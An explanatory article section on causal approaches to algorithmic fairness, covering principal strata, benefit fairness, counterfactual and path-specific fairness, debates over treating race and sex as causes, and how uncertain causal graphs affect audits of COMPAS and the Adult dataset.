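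Imai and Jiang avoid this conflict by comparing people on both potential outcomes. In their main example, a judge either detains an arrestee (D = 1) or releases him (D = 0) until his case ends, and Y = 1 means that he commits a new crime in the meantime. The pair (Y⁰, Y¹) sorts arrestees into four *principal strata*, a concept that Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin introduced in 2002:

- *Safe* arrestees would commit no new crime under either decision (Y⁰ = 0, Y¹ = 0).
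- *Preventable* cases would commit one only if the judge released them (Y⁰ = 1, Y¹ = 0).
- *Dangerous* arrestees would commit one under either decision (Y⁰ = 1, Y¹ = 1).
- *Backlash* cases would commit one only if the judge detained them (Y⁰ = 0, Y¹ = 1).

Principal fairness holds when the judge detains the same share of each group within every stratum:

P(D = 1 | Y⁰ = y₀, Y¹ = y₁, A = 0) = P(D = 1 | Y⁰ = y₀, Y¹ = y₁, A = 1), for every pair (y₀, y₁).

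A decision can change the recorded outcome, but it cannot move anyone to another stratum. The strata depend on which outcome one studies, so a judge could be fair with respect to new crimes and unfair with respect to missed court dates.

### Equal rates within strata, unequal rates elsewhere

Imai and Jiang illustrate the criterion with 500 invented arrestees in each of two groups.

| Stratum | Group 1: detained | Group 2: detained | Rate in both groups |
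|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 30 of 150 | 40 of 200 | 20% |
| Preventable | 70 of 140 | 80 of 160 | 50% |
| Dangerous | 120 of 150 | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| Backlash | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 50% |
| Everyone | 250 of 500 | 220 of 500 | |

The rates match in every stratum, so principal fairness holds. The same decisions fail all the criteria in the next table, applied here to decisions instead of predictions.

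| Criterion | Rate it compares | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Detained, among everyone | 50% | 44% |
| Equalized odds | Detained, among those who committed a new crime | 60% | 50% |
| | Detained, among those who did not | 40% | 40% |
| Predictive parity | New crime, among the detained | 60% | 45% |
| | New crime, among the released | 40% | 36% |
| Counterfactual equalized odds | Detained, among those with Y⁰ = 1 | 66% | 62% |
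| | Detained, among those with Y⁰ = 0 | 29% | 25% |

The criteria fail because each pools people from several strata. Arrestees with Y⁰ = 1, for example, are either dangerous or preventable. The judge detains 80% of the dangerous and 50% of the preventable in both groups, but the dangerous make up 150 of the 290 arrestees with Y⁰ = 1 in group 1 and only 100 of the 260 in group 2. The judge therefore detains 190 of the 290 (66%) in group 1 and 160 of the 260 (62%) in group 2. A coarser criterion related to principal fairness also fails here. It compares two classes, the people whom a decision would help and everyone else, and Imai and Jiang credit Kallus and Zhou with proposing it independently. If we count only the preventable as helped, the judge detains 50% of everyone else in group 1 and 41% in group 2.

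These gaps disappear if the groups have the same mix of strata and the judge detains the same share of each stratum in both groups. D and Y then have the same joint distribution in both groups, so every rate in the second table must match. For counterfactual equalized odds alone, the mix can differ as long as people with the same Y⁰ have the same rate of Y¹ = 1 in both groups. If nobody could commit a crime in detention, Y¹ would be 0 for everyone and the two criteria would be identical.

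The converse is that demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together imply principal fairness. It holds if the mix of strata is the same in both groups and the decision never causes the bad outcome (Y¹ ≤ Y⁰ for everyone). This second assumption, *monotonicity*, rules out backlash cases in the bail example. Each group then has three unknown detention rates, one per remaining stratum, and records of D and Y supply three independent numbers per group. With backlash cases there are four unknown rates, and the records can look the same for both groups while the rates within strata differ.

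Imai and Jiang doubt that real groups have the same mix of strata. They assume that race does not in itself make anyone dangerous, but discrimination can affect a person's schooling, income and neighbourhood, which affect the risk of crime. They show that the criteria agree again among people who share all the factors through which group and stratum are related, such as their own and their parents' circumstances. They warn against using this result to justify comparing only such people, because a factor that closely tracks race can reintroduce discrimination.

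Without that adjustment, the criterion can inherit past injustice. It permits the higher detention rate in group 1 regardless of what made more of that group dangerous. It also takes the intervention as given. In the lunchtime classroom, giving all 20 places to boys satisfies principal fairness because the stratum of students whom the tutor can help contains no girls. The criterion therefore provides no basis for objecting that the school should have hired a different tutor.

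### Estimating strata that nobody can observe

Nobody can observe a person's stratum, but under monotonicity one can work out how large each stratum is. Let p₀ be the share of a group with Y⁰ = 1 and p₁ the share with Y¹ = 1. Then the safe make up 1 − p₀ of the group, the preventable p₀ − p₁, and the dangerous p₁. If unconfoundedness also holds, p₀ and p₁ come from recorded data, and so do the three detention rates:

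- safe: 1 − P(D = 0, Y = 0 | A)/(1 − p₀)
- preventable: (p₀ − P(Y = 1 | A))/(p₀ − p₁)
- dangerous: P(D = 1, Y = 1 | A)/p₁

The formulas work because, without backlash cases, some people's strata can be identified from their records. Anyone who commits no crime after release must be safe, and anyone who commits a crime in detention must be dangerous. Detention prevents crimes only among the preventable, so the gap between p₀ and the recorded crime rate equals the share of the group that is both preventable and detained.

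The bail table contains backlash cases, so it shows what happens when an auditor assumes there are none. Suppose the auditor knows the true p₀ and p₁, which are 0.58 and 0.42 in group 1 and 0.52 and 0.28 in group 2. The formulas then put the detention rate for safe defendants at 29% in group 1 and 25% in group 2, although the true rate is 20% in both. The auditor would wrongly report discrimination against safe members of group 1.

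Better data cannot replace the assumption, because even a randomized experiment shows only how often Y⁰ and Y¹ equal 1, not how they are paired in the same person. If a job centre assigns training by lottery and finds that 50% of people stay out of work for a year without the course and 30% with it, the course may have helped 20% of people and harmed nobody. The same results would also fit a course that helped 50% and harmed 30%, for instance by keeping them from applying for jobs. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) accordingly places principal fairness on the highest of the three layers in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ranking of causal questions, the layer that concerns the joint distribution of potential outcomes.

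Imai and Jiang propose a sensitivity analysis that assumes a ratio of harmed to helped people and checks how much the answer changes as the ratio varies. In the job-centre example, a ratio of zero gives 20% helped and none harmed, a ratio of one third gives 30% helped and 10% harmed, and a ratio of 0.6 gives the extreme case of 50% helped and 30% harmed. The analysis requires a stronger form of unconfoundedness, in which the decision is unrelated to the pair of outcomes taken together.

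Medical statisticians also use principal strata. *Chasing Shadows* (2024) examined the assumptions that recent clinical-trial papers use to estimate effects within strata, and found that some popular assumptions are implausible and often bound to fail. *Beyond principal ignorability* (2026) derives bounds on these effects without assuming monotonicity, but it does not deal with fairness.

*Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?* (Ichino, Mealli and Viviens, 2025) uses bounds to study Dutch pupils who started secondary school in 2015 and 2016. Teachers first recommended a school track, then had to reconsider if the pupil scored above a cutoff on a national test. Pupils just above and just below the cutoff were otherwise similar. The researchers call pupils *helpable* if they would complete a higher track with a teacher's recommendation but not without it.

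Pupils just above the cutoff were 4.4 percentage points more likely to complete a higher track. This whole gain belongs to helpable pupils, because the recommendation changes the final track only for them. They could make up anywhere from about 4% to 68% of all pupils, so the reconsideration led to a higher recommendation for at least 6.5% of them (4.4 divided by 68) and possibly for all. At least 7% of the pupils who could not complete the higher track also got a higher recommendation. On principal fairness, Ichino and colleagues find that the test scores improved the chances of helpable immigrant pupils and helpable pupils from poorer families, relative to other helpable pupils.

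The same approach can test an algorithm that only advises. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) uses an experiment with pretrial risk scores to measure the largest gap between groups within each stratum, both when judges see the score and when they do not. If the gap is smaller when judges see the score, the algorithm has made their decisions fairer in this sense.

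### Whether hidden strata can ground a duty

A judge who cannot tell a preventable case from a dangerous one cannot apply principal fairness case by case. Imai and Jiang define it only for groups and acknowledge that it may not protect individuals. In their table, the judge detains 120 of the 150 dangerous people in group 1 and releases the other 30, and those 120 have no ground for complaint under the criterion. If the criterion creates a duty, a court or an agency owes it for its decisions as a whole, and an auditor can check compliance only as far as the estimates allow.

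Plecko and Bareinboim (2023) argue in *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* that even a whole institution may be wrong to aim for principal fairness. Their example is a hospital that can operate on half of its cancer patients. Surgery raises a patient's chance of surviving two years by one third of the severity of the illness, on a scale from 0 to 1, equally for men and women. The hospital operates on everyone with a severity above 0.5. Men tend to be more severely ill, so 75% of them get surgery, compared with 25% of women. Among the patients whom surgery would save, the hospital operates on seven in eight men but only half of the women. It therefore violates principal fairness, although it treats men and women of equal severity alike.

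Surgery never harms anyone in this example, so monotonicity holds and the dispute is not about estimation. To operate at equal rates on the men and women whom surgery would save, without doing more operations overall, the hospital would have to lower the threshold for women to about 0.35 and raise it for men to about 0.65. It would then operate on a woman with severity 0.5 and turn away a man with the same severity and expected benefit. By the example's equations, it would also save about 12.0 patients per hundred instead of 12.5.

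The women still have a complaint, since half of those whom surgery would have saved did not get it. But this happened because the hospital could not tell which patients surgery would save. They are only one patient in six, so if a test identified them, the hospital could operate on all of them and the gap would vanish. Principal fairness is useful here for showing who is harmed by poor information, but it is much less convincing as a rule for doctors who must decide with the information they have.

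### Benefit fairness

Plecko and Bareinboim propose to compare people by their expected benefit, which doctors and caseworkers can estimate. With Y = 1 as the bad outcome, the benefit for people with given features is the amount by which the intervention lowers their risk:

Δ = P(Y⁰ = 1 | A, X) − P(Y¹ = 1 | A, X).

*Benefit fairness* holds when people with the same expected benefit receive the intervention at the same rate in every group:

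P(D = 1 | Δ = δ, A = 0) = P(D = 1 | Δ = δ, A = 1), for every δ.

Because Δ uses the two risks separately, one can estimate it under the three assumptions set out earlier, without monotonicity. It equals the share of people helped minus the share harmed, so it cannot distinguish a course that helps 20% of people and harms nobody from one that helps 50% and harms 30%, since Δ is 0.2 for both.

A decision-maker with a limited budget can satisfy benefit fairness by giving places to the people with the highest Δ first and working down until the places run out. If people are tied for the last places, a lottery with the same odds for each group decides among them. Plecko and Bareinboim prove that no other policy with the same information and budget achieves a better expected outcome. A decision-maker who already wants to do the most good can therefore meet the criterion without giving up any expected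 benefit, and they call it a minimal requirement. The criterion can detect departures from the ranking by benefit, but a policy that follows the ranking always satisfies it. The hospital that operates on 75% of men and 25% of women does so.

They applied it to records of 50,827 intensive-care patients in Boston. Doctors put 10.6% of them on mechanical ventilation, and men were 2.2 percentage points more likely to get it than women. When the researchers sorted patients into tenths by estimated benefit, women were less likely to be ventilated in every tenth. Allocating the same number of ventilators by estimated benefit would have reduced the gap to 0.9 points. These figures depend heavily on unconfoundedness, but the estimates used only sex, age and three clinical measures, and doctors could see much more. The outcome was oxygen saturation in the three hours after ventilation, not survival.

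For cases where the benefit reflects something unfair, Plecko and Bareinboim offer *causal benefit fairness*, which corrects Δ before ranking people. In their cancer example, women are less severely ill because they are screened regularly and diagnosed earlier. The clinicians consider this an unfair reason for women to get fewer operations, so they estimate how ill each woman would be without these advantages, assuming the order of severity among women would stay the same. If there is capacity to operate on half of the patients, the corrected ranking leads to surgery for women with a severity above about 0.29 and men above about 0.71, which is half of each sex.

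A woman with severity 0.4 then gets an operation that raises her chance of survival by 13 percentage points, while a man with severity 0.6 goes without one that would have raised his by 20. Many people would find this harder to defend than the original gap, especially since the gap arose from better care for women. Under this method, the decision-maker must judge which causes of a difference in benefit are unfair, and the correction is only as good as that judgement. The method also relies on what would happen if a person's sex were different, so it needs a causal model of what sex affects.

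### Counterfactual utilities

The criteria so far take as given which outcome matters and to whom. *Generalizing Group Fairness in Machine Learning via Utilities* (Blandin and Kash, 2023) makes both part of the definition. A benefit W measures how good the result is for each person, and C measures its cost to the decision-maker. A result is good for the person if W is at least a threshold τ, and good for the decision-maker if C is at most a threshold ρ.

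Their version of demographic parity requires that the same share of each group gets a good result:

P(W ≥ τ | A = 0) = P(W ≥ τ | A = 1).

Suppose a bank approves loans for 100 applicants from each of two equally large groups, and 90 borrowers in one group and 60 in the other repay. Approvals are equal, but defaulting leaves a borrower worse off, so the groups do not benefit equally.

Blandin and Kash's version of equal opportunity requires that the same share of *qualified* people in each group get a good result. A person is qualified if some available decision rule would give a good result for both sides. The standard version counts as qualified only people whose recorded outcome was good, but the decision itself can affect that outcome. Suppose 100 arrestees would commit no crime if released, and 50 of them are backlash cases, who would commit a crime if detained. A judge releases the 50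 safe arrestees and detains the backlash cases, who then commit crimes. Everyone without a recorded new crime was released, so the judge appears to have released every qualified person. Blandin and Kash call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Under their definition, all 100 are qualified and the judge released only half of them.

In the bail case, release is good for the arrestee and the absence of crime is good for the court, so the qualified people are those who would commit no crime if released (Y⁰ = 0). The test is then the same as one half of counterfactual equalized odds and needs only Y⁰, which is easier to estimate than the strata. The judge's decisions in Imai and Jiang's table fail the test, because the judge releases 150 of 210 qualified people in group 1 (71%) and 180 of 240 in group 2 (75%).

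The restriction to qualified people also leaves a large gap because it excludes preventable cases, where no decision is good for both sides, since the person either goes to jail or commits a crime. A judge could detain every preventable person in one group and release every one in the other without violating equal opportunity in this sense, but principal fairness would forbid this.

The framework does not always avoid the problem of unobservable pairs either. If a job centre counts finding work as the good result for both sides, Anna is qualified if she would find work with the training or without it. The number of qualified people then depends on how Y⁰ and Y¹ are paired, which no experiment can reveal without a further assumption such as monotonicity.

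The framework is most useful where there is no single prediction to compare with an outcome. Blandin and Kash apply it to clustering and to systems that make a series of decisions about the same person. Drawing electoral districts is an example of clustering, and the effect on one voter depends on who else is in the district. *Fairness Over Utilities Via Multi-Objective Rewards* (2022) recasts their definitions as a multi-objective optimization problem, so that a system can learn to pursue fairness alongside the decision-maker's own goals.

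The result depends on the choice of W, C and the two thresholds, and the decision-maker's costs help determine who has a claim to equal treatment. If a job centre sets ρ so low that long courses are too expensive, people who could find work only after a long course no longer count as qualified. The centre can then reject women and men in this group at different rates and still satisfy the criterion.

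## Counterfactual fairness: the same person in another group

The criteria so far take people's records as given. Suppose Anna spent years out of work because women usually do most of the childcare, and the gap raised her risk score. Comparing women and men with the same Y⁰, or the same expected benefit from training, does not show how being a woman affected her record. Counterfactual fairness requires that her prediction would have been the same if she had been a man.

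Kusner and colleagues define it for a person with recorded features x and group a:

P(Ŷₐ = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷₐ′ = y | X = x, A = a),

for every prediction y and every other group a′. Ŷₐ′ is the prediction she would have had in group a′. The same facts stand after the bar on both sides, so the comparison is between two versions of Anna, not between Anna and some man. The condition uses probabilities because a record rarely settles everything about a person. Kusner and colleagues reject a weaker condition on average effects, because it could hold even if a change of group would harm half of the people and benefit the other half.

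Nobody can observe Ŷₐ′, so one has to compute it from a *structural causal model*, a tool that Judea Pearl developed. The model has an equation for each recorded feature, which gives the feature's value from its causes. It also has hidden traits U, which are unrecorded causes that nothing else in the model affects. One can draw the equations as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value and keeping the others.

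### Anna as a man

Suppose the job centre records how many of the last ten years a person worked (X₁) and her last monthly wage in thousands of euros (X₂). An invented model of these features, and a score that uses them, might be:

X₁ = 8 − 2A + U₁

X₂ = 1 + 0.25X₁ − 0.5A + U₂

S = 1.1 − 0.05X₁ − 0.1X₂

In this model, being a woman (A = 1) reduces work experience by two years and, at equal experience, monthly wage by €500. Anna worked for five years and earned €2,000, so her score is 0.65 and the centre flags her at a threshold of 0.5. Kusner and colleagues use three steps from Pearl to work out what would have happened to her as a man.

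1. *Infer the hidden traits.* Solving the equations for Anna gives U₁ = 5 − 8 + 2 = −1, which means that she worked a year less than the model's typical woman. It also gives U₂ = 2 − 1 − 1.25 + 0.5 = 0.25, so she earned €250 more than is typical for a woman with her experience.
2. *Change the group.* Set A to 0, and keep U₁ and U₂ as they are.
3. *Recompute the features and the prediction.* Now X₁ = 8 − 1 = 7 and X₂ = 1 + 1.75 + 0.25 = 3, so S = 1.1 − 0.35 − 0.3 = 0.45.

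As a man, Anna would have worked seven years, earned €3,000 and not been flagged. The predictor is therefore not counterfactually fair, although the score never uses gender. Leaving the group out of a model, which researchers call *fairness through unawareness*, does not help when the group affects other features the model uses.

Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the group does not affect, such as U₁ and U₂ here. The centre can do this by subtracting 0.2 from every woman's score. Everyone's score then equals 0.4 − 0.075U₁ − 0.1U₂, and Anna's is 0.45 whether she is a woman or a man. If the hidden traits have the same distribution in both groups, the corrected score also satisfies demographic parity.

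The correction gives different scores to two people with identical files. A man who also worked five years and earned €2,000 has hidden traits of −3 and −0.25, and his score stays at 0.65. Anna's score is lower because, in this model, her five years are a better sign than his. The criterion also does not determine the level of the scores. The centre could meet it equally well by adding 0.2 to every man's score instead, which would flag many more men. If the centre helps people at the highest risk first, subtracting 0.2 from Anna's score moves her down the queue, even though the obstacles that reduced her years of work may still be there.

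Sometimes an ordinary regression makes the correction automatically. In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, a car insurer predicts accidents from the colour of the car. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Drivers of a certain race also prefer red cars, but they do not drive more aggressively or have more accidents. A regression on colour alone charges drivers of that race too much. A regression on colour and race gives race a coefficient that exactly cancels its influence on colour, so the insurer has to use race to be fair. This works only because neither race nor the colour of the car affects accidents. If the group also affects the outcome, for instance because employers discriminate, the regression includes that effect and the prediction becomes unfair again.

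### Predicting law-school grades

Kusner and colleagues tested the idea on 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, using survey data that the Law School Admission Council published in 1998. They tried to predict a student's average first-year grade from earlier grades and the LSAT, an entrance exam. They believed that race and sex influence all three results, so no recorded feature was safe to use and they had to construct hidden traits.

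One of their predictors, Fair K, is based on the assumption that a single hidden trait, "knowledge", affects all three results and is unrelated to race and sex. It estimates each student's knowledge and uses it to predict the first-year grade. The other, Fair Add, predicts the grade from how far each student's exam score and earlier grades lie above or below what one would expect from race and sex. Kusner and colleagues fitted the predictors on 80% of the students and tested them on the rest.

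| Predictor | Information used | Typical error (root mean squared) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Exam, earlier grades, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Exam, earlier grades | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | Distances from expected results | 0.918 |
| Fair K | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The errors of the two fair predictors are 5% and 6% larger than those of the full model. Some of this loss of accuracy may be harmless, because the test compares predictions with first-year grades, which Kusner and colleagues think are biased.

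They then checked the other two predictors for counterfactual fairness by generating students from the fitted knowledge model, once with their recorded race and sex and once with a different race or sex. The full model's predictions shifted whenever race changed. The unaware model's predictions shifted less, but it was not fair either. Changing sex made almost no difference, because sex had little influence on exam scores and grades in the fitted model. This check shows how the predictors behave if the knowledge model is true, but provides no evidence that it is. Kusner and colleagues defend the approach by saying that researchers usually assess causal methods on data that satisfy the methods' assumptions.

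The most consequential assumption is that knowledge is unrelated to race. If segregated schools taught black students less, the model could not represent that, and their lower results would appear as an effect of race on the tests. Kusner and colleagues make a similar assumption in an analysis of 38,609 men whom New York police stopped in 2014. Officers arrested 12.1% of the white men and 19.8% of the black Hispanic men. In the model, arrests, frisks and searches depend on race and on a hidden trait called "criminality", defined as unrelated to race. They offer this model as an illustration and do not claim that it has a solid theoretical basis.

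### Permitted and forbidden routes

Group membership may influence some decisions in acceptable ways. The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, described in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020). The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but within departments women did about as well as men or slightly better. The overall gap arose because women more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

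Kusner and colleagues consider this gap acceptable if the choice of department was the applicant's own. For such cases they define a path-dependent version of their criterion, a form of what other researchers call *path-specific fairness*. The analyst lists the routes from group to prediction that count as unfair, then changes the group and recomputes only the features on those routes. All other features keep their recorded values.

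Suppose the job centre decides that time out of work is a legitimate reason for a higher score, whatever caused it, but that unequal pay is not. We then keep Anna's five years fixed when we set A to 0. Her wage becomes 1 + 1.25 + 0.25 = 2.5 and her score 0.60. She would be above the threshold as a woman or as a man, so the flag passes the test. The same flag failed on the same data when we counted the route through lost years as unfair, so the result depends on the judgement about childcare.

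The criterion does not specify who should make that judgement. Kusner and colleagues made it for Berkeley, arguing that free will overrides whatever cultural background led women to choose as they did. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) describes the "causal fairness technician" as keeping only the effects along paths deemed fair. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, argue that the technical analysis should not settle the matter. Domain experts, auditors, lawyers and the people affected may all have something to contribute, and the institution should take responsibility for the decision. At a job centre, that would mean asking jobseekers with care duties, and probably a legislature, whether a career break is a reason that may count.

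### Whether sex or race can be a cause

Pearl's *Causality* cites a court that also imagined changing a person's group. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, the court asked whether the employer would have treated an employee of a different race the same way if everything else had been equal. Another essay in Phenomenal World (2019) questions whether this comparison is the right theory of discrimination. Counterfactual fairness does not hold everything else equal, since Anna's work history and wage change with her gender. But it still treats gender as one variable, and her work history and wage as its effects.

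Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this is a conceptual mistake. Their argument has five steps:

1. Causal models of this kind assume *modularity*, which means that each arrow in the graph stands for a separate mechanism that one could change without disturbing the others.
2. Some relations between things are not causal but *constitutive*. Two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom do not cause a water molecule, because they are what it consists of.
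3. Sex, as a category that matters for discrimination, consists partly of social facts, such as the belief that mathematics is a subject for men and the fact that more men apply to study it.
4. Changing these facts therefore changes what it means to be a woman or a man. It does not remove one effect of sex and leave the category as it was.
5. A graph that has arrows from sex to such facts therefore misdescribes sex, and the "direct effect of sex" that one calculates from it cannot settle whether a practice is discriminatory.

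Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate the fourth step with religion. If a graph has an arrow from being Catholic to attending Sunday Mass, modularity implies that all Catholics could attend a synagogue on Saturday instead without changing the meaning of "Catholic" or any of its other effects. They find this absurd, because attending Mass and believing in the resurrection are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is.

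In the third step, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex with having attached earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps unkind, but nobody would pass a law against it. If society steered people with attached earlobes towards certain subjects and jobs, rejecting them would be a different kind of wrong. They conclude that sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong because of the social facts about sex, so a model that strips those facts away removes what makes it distinctive.

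In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) separates two objections to treating race as a cause, which critics often treat as one. Many statisticians say that race cannot be a cause because nobody can assign it and because everything else about a person comes after it. She considers this a practical difficulty and thinks the deeper problem is the idea that a person could change race and otherwise stay the same. In the United States, race shapes where people live, which schools they attend and how others interpret what they do. Isolating the effect of race, she says, is like isolating the effect of being Germany rather than Uruguay after setting aside each country's history, institutions and language. In her view, a practice is discriminatory when it acts on or reproduces some aspect of the category in a morally objectionable way. Applying this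 definition requires a theory of the category and a theory of justice, and she does not claim to supply either.

The argument has less force against counterfactual fairness than against questions about whole populations, such as how Berkeley would treat women if as many women as men applied to study mathematics. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's claim is about the category in society as a whole, and they accept that an individual can depart from the pattern, as a Catholic who never goes to Mass does. Counterfactual fairness changes one person's group and leaves society alone. If Anna alone had been a man, being a man would still mean what it does now, and the equations could stay the same. But in a world where as many women as men applied to study mathematics, being a woman might well mean something different.

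Path-specific fairness is more open to this objection, because it keeps some of a person's features fixed while her group changes, and the same feature can mean something different in another group. Employers may judge a five-year career break more harshly on a man's CV than on a woman's. If so, an equation for Anna's wage as a man with the same break is wrong unless it includes a term for this difference. The analyst can only add this term by learning from outside the model how employers judge such breaks. This supports Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's more modest demand, that researchers state what they think a category consists of before they calculate its effects.

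### Changing what the decision-maker sees

One reply is to change only what a decision-maker perceives. The statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed this in 2011. They study the employer rather than the applicant, and the intervention happens when the employer learns the applicant's race. Anything that happened earlier counts as background. Researchers had long used the same idea in *audit studies*, which send out matched applicants or CVs that differ only in a sign of group membership. A well-known example sent employers identical CVs under names such as Emily Walsh and Lakisha Washington. Many researchers regard such studies as the gold standard for detecting discrimination, according to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025).

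At the job centre, this test means changing the gender marker in Anna's file and leaving her work history and wage alone. The formula does not use gender, so her score stays at 0.65 and passes. It failed under counterfactual fairness because her history and wage changed too. Intervening on perception avoids the metaphysical dispute by addressing a narrower question. Greiner and Rubin acknowledge that their approach depends on being willing to clear the decision-maker of responsibility for earlier events. That may be reasonable for one employer, but it is a large concession for a public service that exists partly to make up for disadvantages in the labour market.

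Kohler-Hausmann thinks her objection also applies to the narrower question. She argues that a high-school diploma on a CV with a black-sounding name is not equivalent to the same diploma on a CV with a white-sounding name, because American schools are segregated and unequal, and employers know it. To make the two applicants equivalent, the researcher would have to know how race affects the meaning of each qualification and offset that effect. She still regards audit studies as good evidence of discrimination. She thinks they are convincing because most people believe that applicants with the same credentials should be treated the same whatever their race, not because the studies isolate the effect of race.

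The dispute matters in court. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) write that causal inference researchers predominantly define the effect of race as the effect of perceived race, and commonly equate this with "disparate treatment", the legal term for treating people differently because of their race. If the two are the same, a study that finds no effect of perceived race can discredit a claim of discrimination.

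Kusner and colleagues instead treat a change of race or sex as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be feasible alone, although nobody could make them all at once. For example, randomizing the names on job applications changes the perceived race of applicants. Kusner and colleagues think it is counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes, because unfairness is real only if there are plausible causal chains from a person's group to what happens to her.

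The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow reached a similar view in 2016, describing race as a "bundle of sticks" that includes elements such as names, dialect and neighbourhood. A researcher can manipulate one element and measure its effect. Kohler-Hausmann replies that this assumes race as a whole would keep its effects when one element changes, which is the assumption in dispute.

Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality*, avoid the dispute by not intervening on the group. In their framework, a social category is a way of dividing people into sets, and the causal model describes how a real measure, such as a recruitment stand at a careers fair, affects the outcomes in each set. They need to assume only that the categories contain people, not what race or gender is. The model can still go wrong if it contains two features that are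 both part of what defines a category, so they allow at most one. The framework can be used to find which measures would reduce a gap between groups, but not to answer Anna's question about whether her own score would have been different if she had been a man.

### Which graph?

Even if a person's group can be a cause, no amount of data can fully determine the right equations. Suppose that U₁ is assertiveness, and that employers reward it in men but penalize it in women. For women, the first equation then becomes X₁ = 8 − 2A − U₁. If assertiveness is equally likely to be above or below average, this model predicts the same distribution of careers as the original for both women and men. Even an experiment that could assign gender would not distinguish the two models.

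But Anna's counterfactual is different. Her five years of work now imply U₁ = 1, so as a man she would have worked nine years, earned €3,500 and scored 0.30. The corrected score, which subtracts 0.2 for women, was counterfactually fair in the original model but is not in this one, because Anna gets 0.45 as a woman and 0.30 as a man. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that structural equations cannot in general be falsified and advise treating them as provisional. They also point to a method for training a predictor that is approximately fair under several competing models at once.

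In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim propose another response: reporting a range. Their algorithm infers a graph from the data, discards arrows that contradict background knowledge, and samples many sets of equations that fit both the graph and the data. It reports the interval that contains 95% of the results, which is not a strict bound because the other 5% fall outside it.

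They applied this to COMPAS, counting scores above 5 out of 10 as high. In their graph, race has no effect on the score, either directly or through charges and prior convictions, but hidden factors link race to the defendant's record. The graph alone therefore implies that COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness for race. Even so, African-American defendants were 25 percentage points more likely than others to get a high score. Rho and colleagues attribute this whole gap to a *spurious effect*, meaning one that arises from shared causes, and estimate it at 23 to 28 points. They argue that the effect should still be considered unfair, because the outcome is an algorithm's output and nobody knows all the factors behind it.

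The direction of the effect of sex depended on the defendant's charge and prior convictions. If a woman with a misdemeanour charge and at most two prior convictions had been a man, her chance of a high score would have been 8 to 47 percentage points higher. For a woman with a felony charge and more than two prior convictions, it would have been 2 to 41 points lower. These ranges indicate the direction of the effect but are too wide to estimate its size well.

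A second analysis of the COMPAS records reached the opposite conclusion about race. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério and colleagues trained three classifiers on these records without race as an input. They required race, age and sex to come before criminal record in the causal order, and allowed no arrows among race, age and sex. An algorithm then searched for causal graphs that fit 100 resampled versions of the data. Changing white defendants to black turned 26% to 42% of their low-risk predictions into high-risk ones, depending on the classifier. Changing black defendants to white turned 28% to 39% of their high-risk predictions into low-risk ones.

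One analysis used the COMPAS scores and the other newly trained classifiers, but they disagree mainly because they treat hidden causes differently. Rho and colleagues allow unrecorded factors to explain the association between race and criminal record. Valério and colleagues assume there are no such factors, so an association between race and prior convictions has to come from arrows between recorded variables. Their ordering of the variables then allows race to be a cause of the convictions. For one classifier, their interval for the share of changed predictions runs from 28.8% to 28.8% because all the graphs that met their conditions gave the same answer, but those conditions may be wrong.

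Their experiment with 1,000 simulated people shows how much the result depends on the background knowledge assumed. With none, changing the group turned about 21% of negative predictions into positive ones, with an interval from zero to about 70%. When they required the group to come before the other features, the share rose to nearly 60%. When they instead forbade an arrow from the group to one particular feature, it fell below 1%, with a narrow interval for two of the three classifiers. An auditor who wrongly ruled out that arrow would confidently report that the classifier was fair.

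Zanna and colleagues make a similar comparison using the Adult dataset, a collection of 48,842 US census records that researchers use to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They ran three standard algorithms that infer causal graphs from data:

- The PC algorithm found a direct arrow from sex to income and several indirect routes, for example through marital status and working hours.
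- The GES algorithm found a direct arrow from sex to income but no route from race.
- The FCI algorithm, which allows for hidden causes, left most relations unresolved, and the only route it fully established was from marital status.

No single route from a protected attribute to income appeared in all three. Someone who ran only GES might report that race does not affect income, but the result shows only that GES found no route from race to income among these variables. The dataset does not cover inherited wealth, discrimination by employers or access to good schools, so a graph of its variables cannot show their effects.

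Zanna and colleagues use the term *causal authority* for the weight that such a finding gains when an institution relies on it, for instance to declare a disparity legitimate or to decide that no correction is necessary. They argue that this weight should match the strength of the evidence, and that "unresolved" is an acceptable result of an audit. To keep the uncertainty visible, they propose that a *Causal Card* accompany each fairness claim. The card records which graphs the analysts considered, what they assumed and left out, whether the finding held under the alternatives, and what the institution did in response. In their card for the Adult data, they classify the claims about sex and race as sensitive to assumptions or unresolved. A card for the COMPAS records could show the two incompatible results side by side. Zanna and colleagues have not tested whether reading such a card changes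 officials' decisions.

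## How these criteria differ from group and individual fairness

Counterfactual fairness depends on a causal model that no data can fully confirm. Individual fairness and group criteria such as demographic parity don't need such a model. Zezulka and Genin sort the criteria by their inputs. Group criteria use only the joint distribution of the recorded variables, meaning how often each combination of group, features, score, decision and outcome occurs. Individual fairness adds a measure of how similar two people are, and causal criteria add the causal structure behind the data. Counterfactual and potential-outcome criteria need different parts of that structure because they consider changes to different variables.

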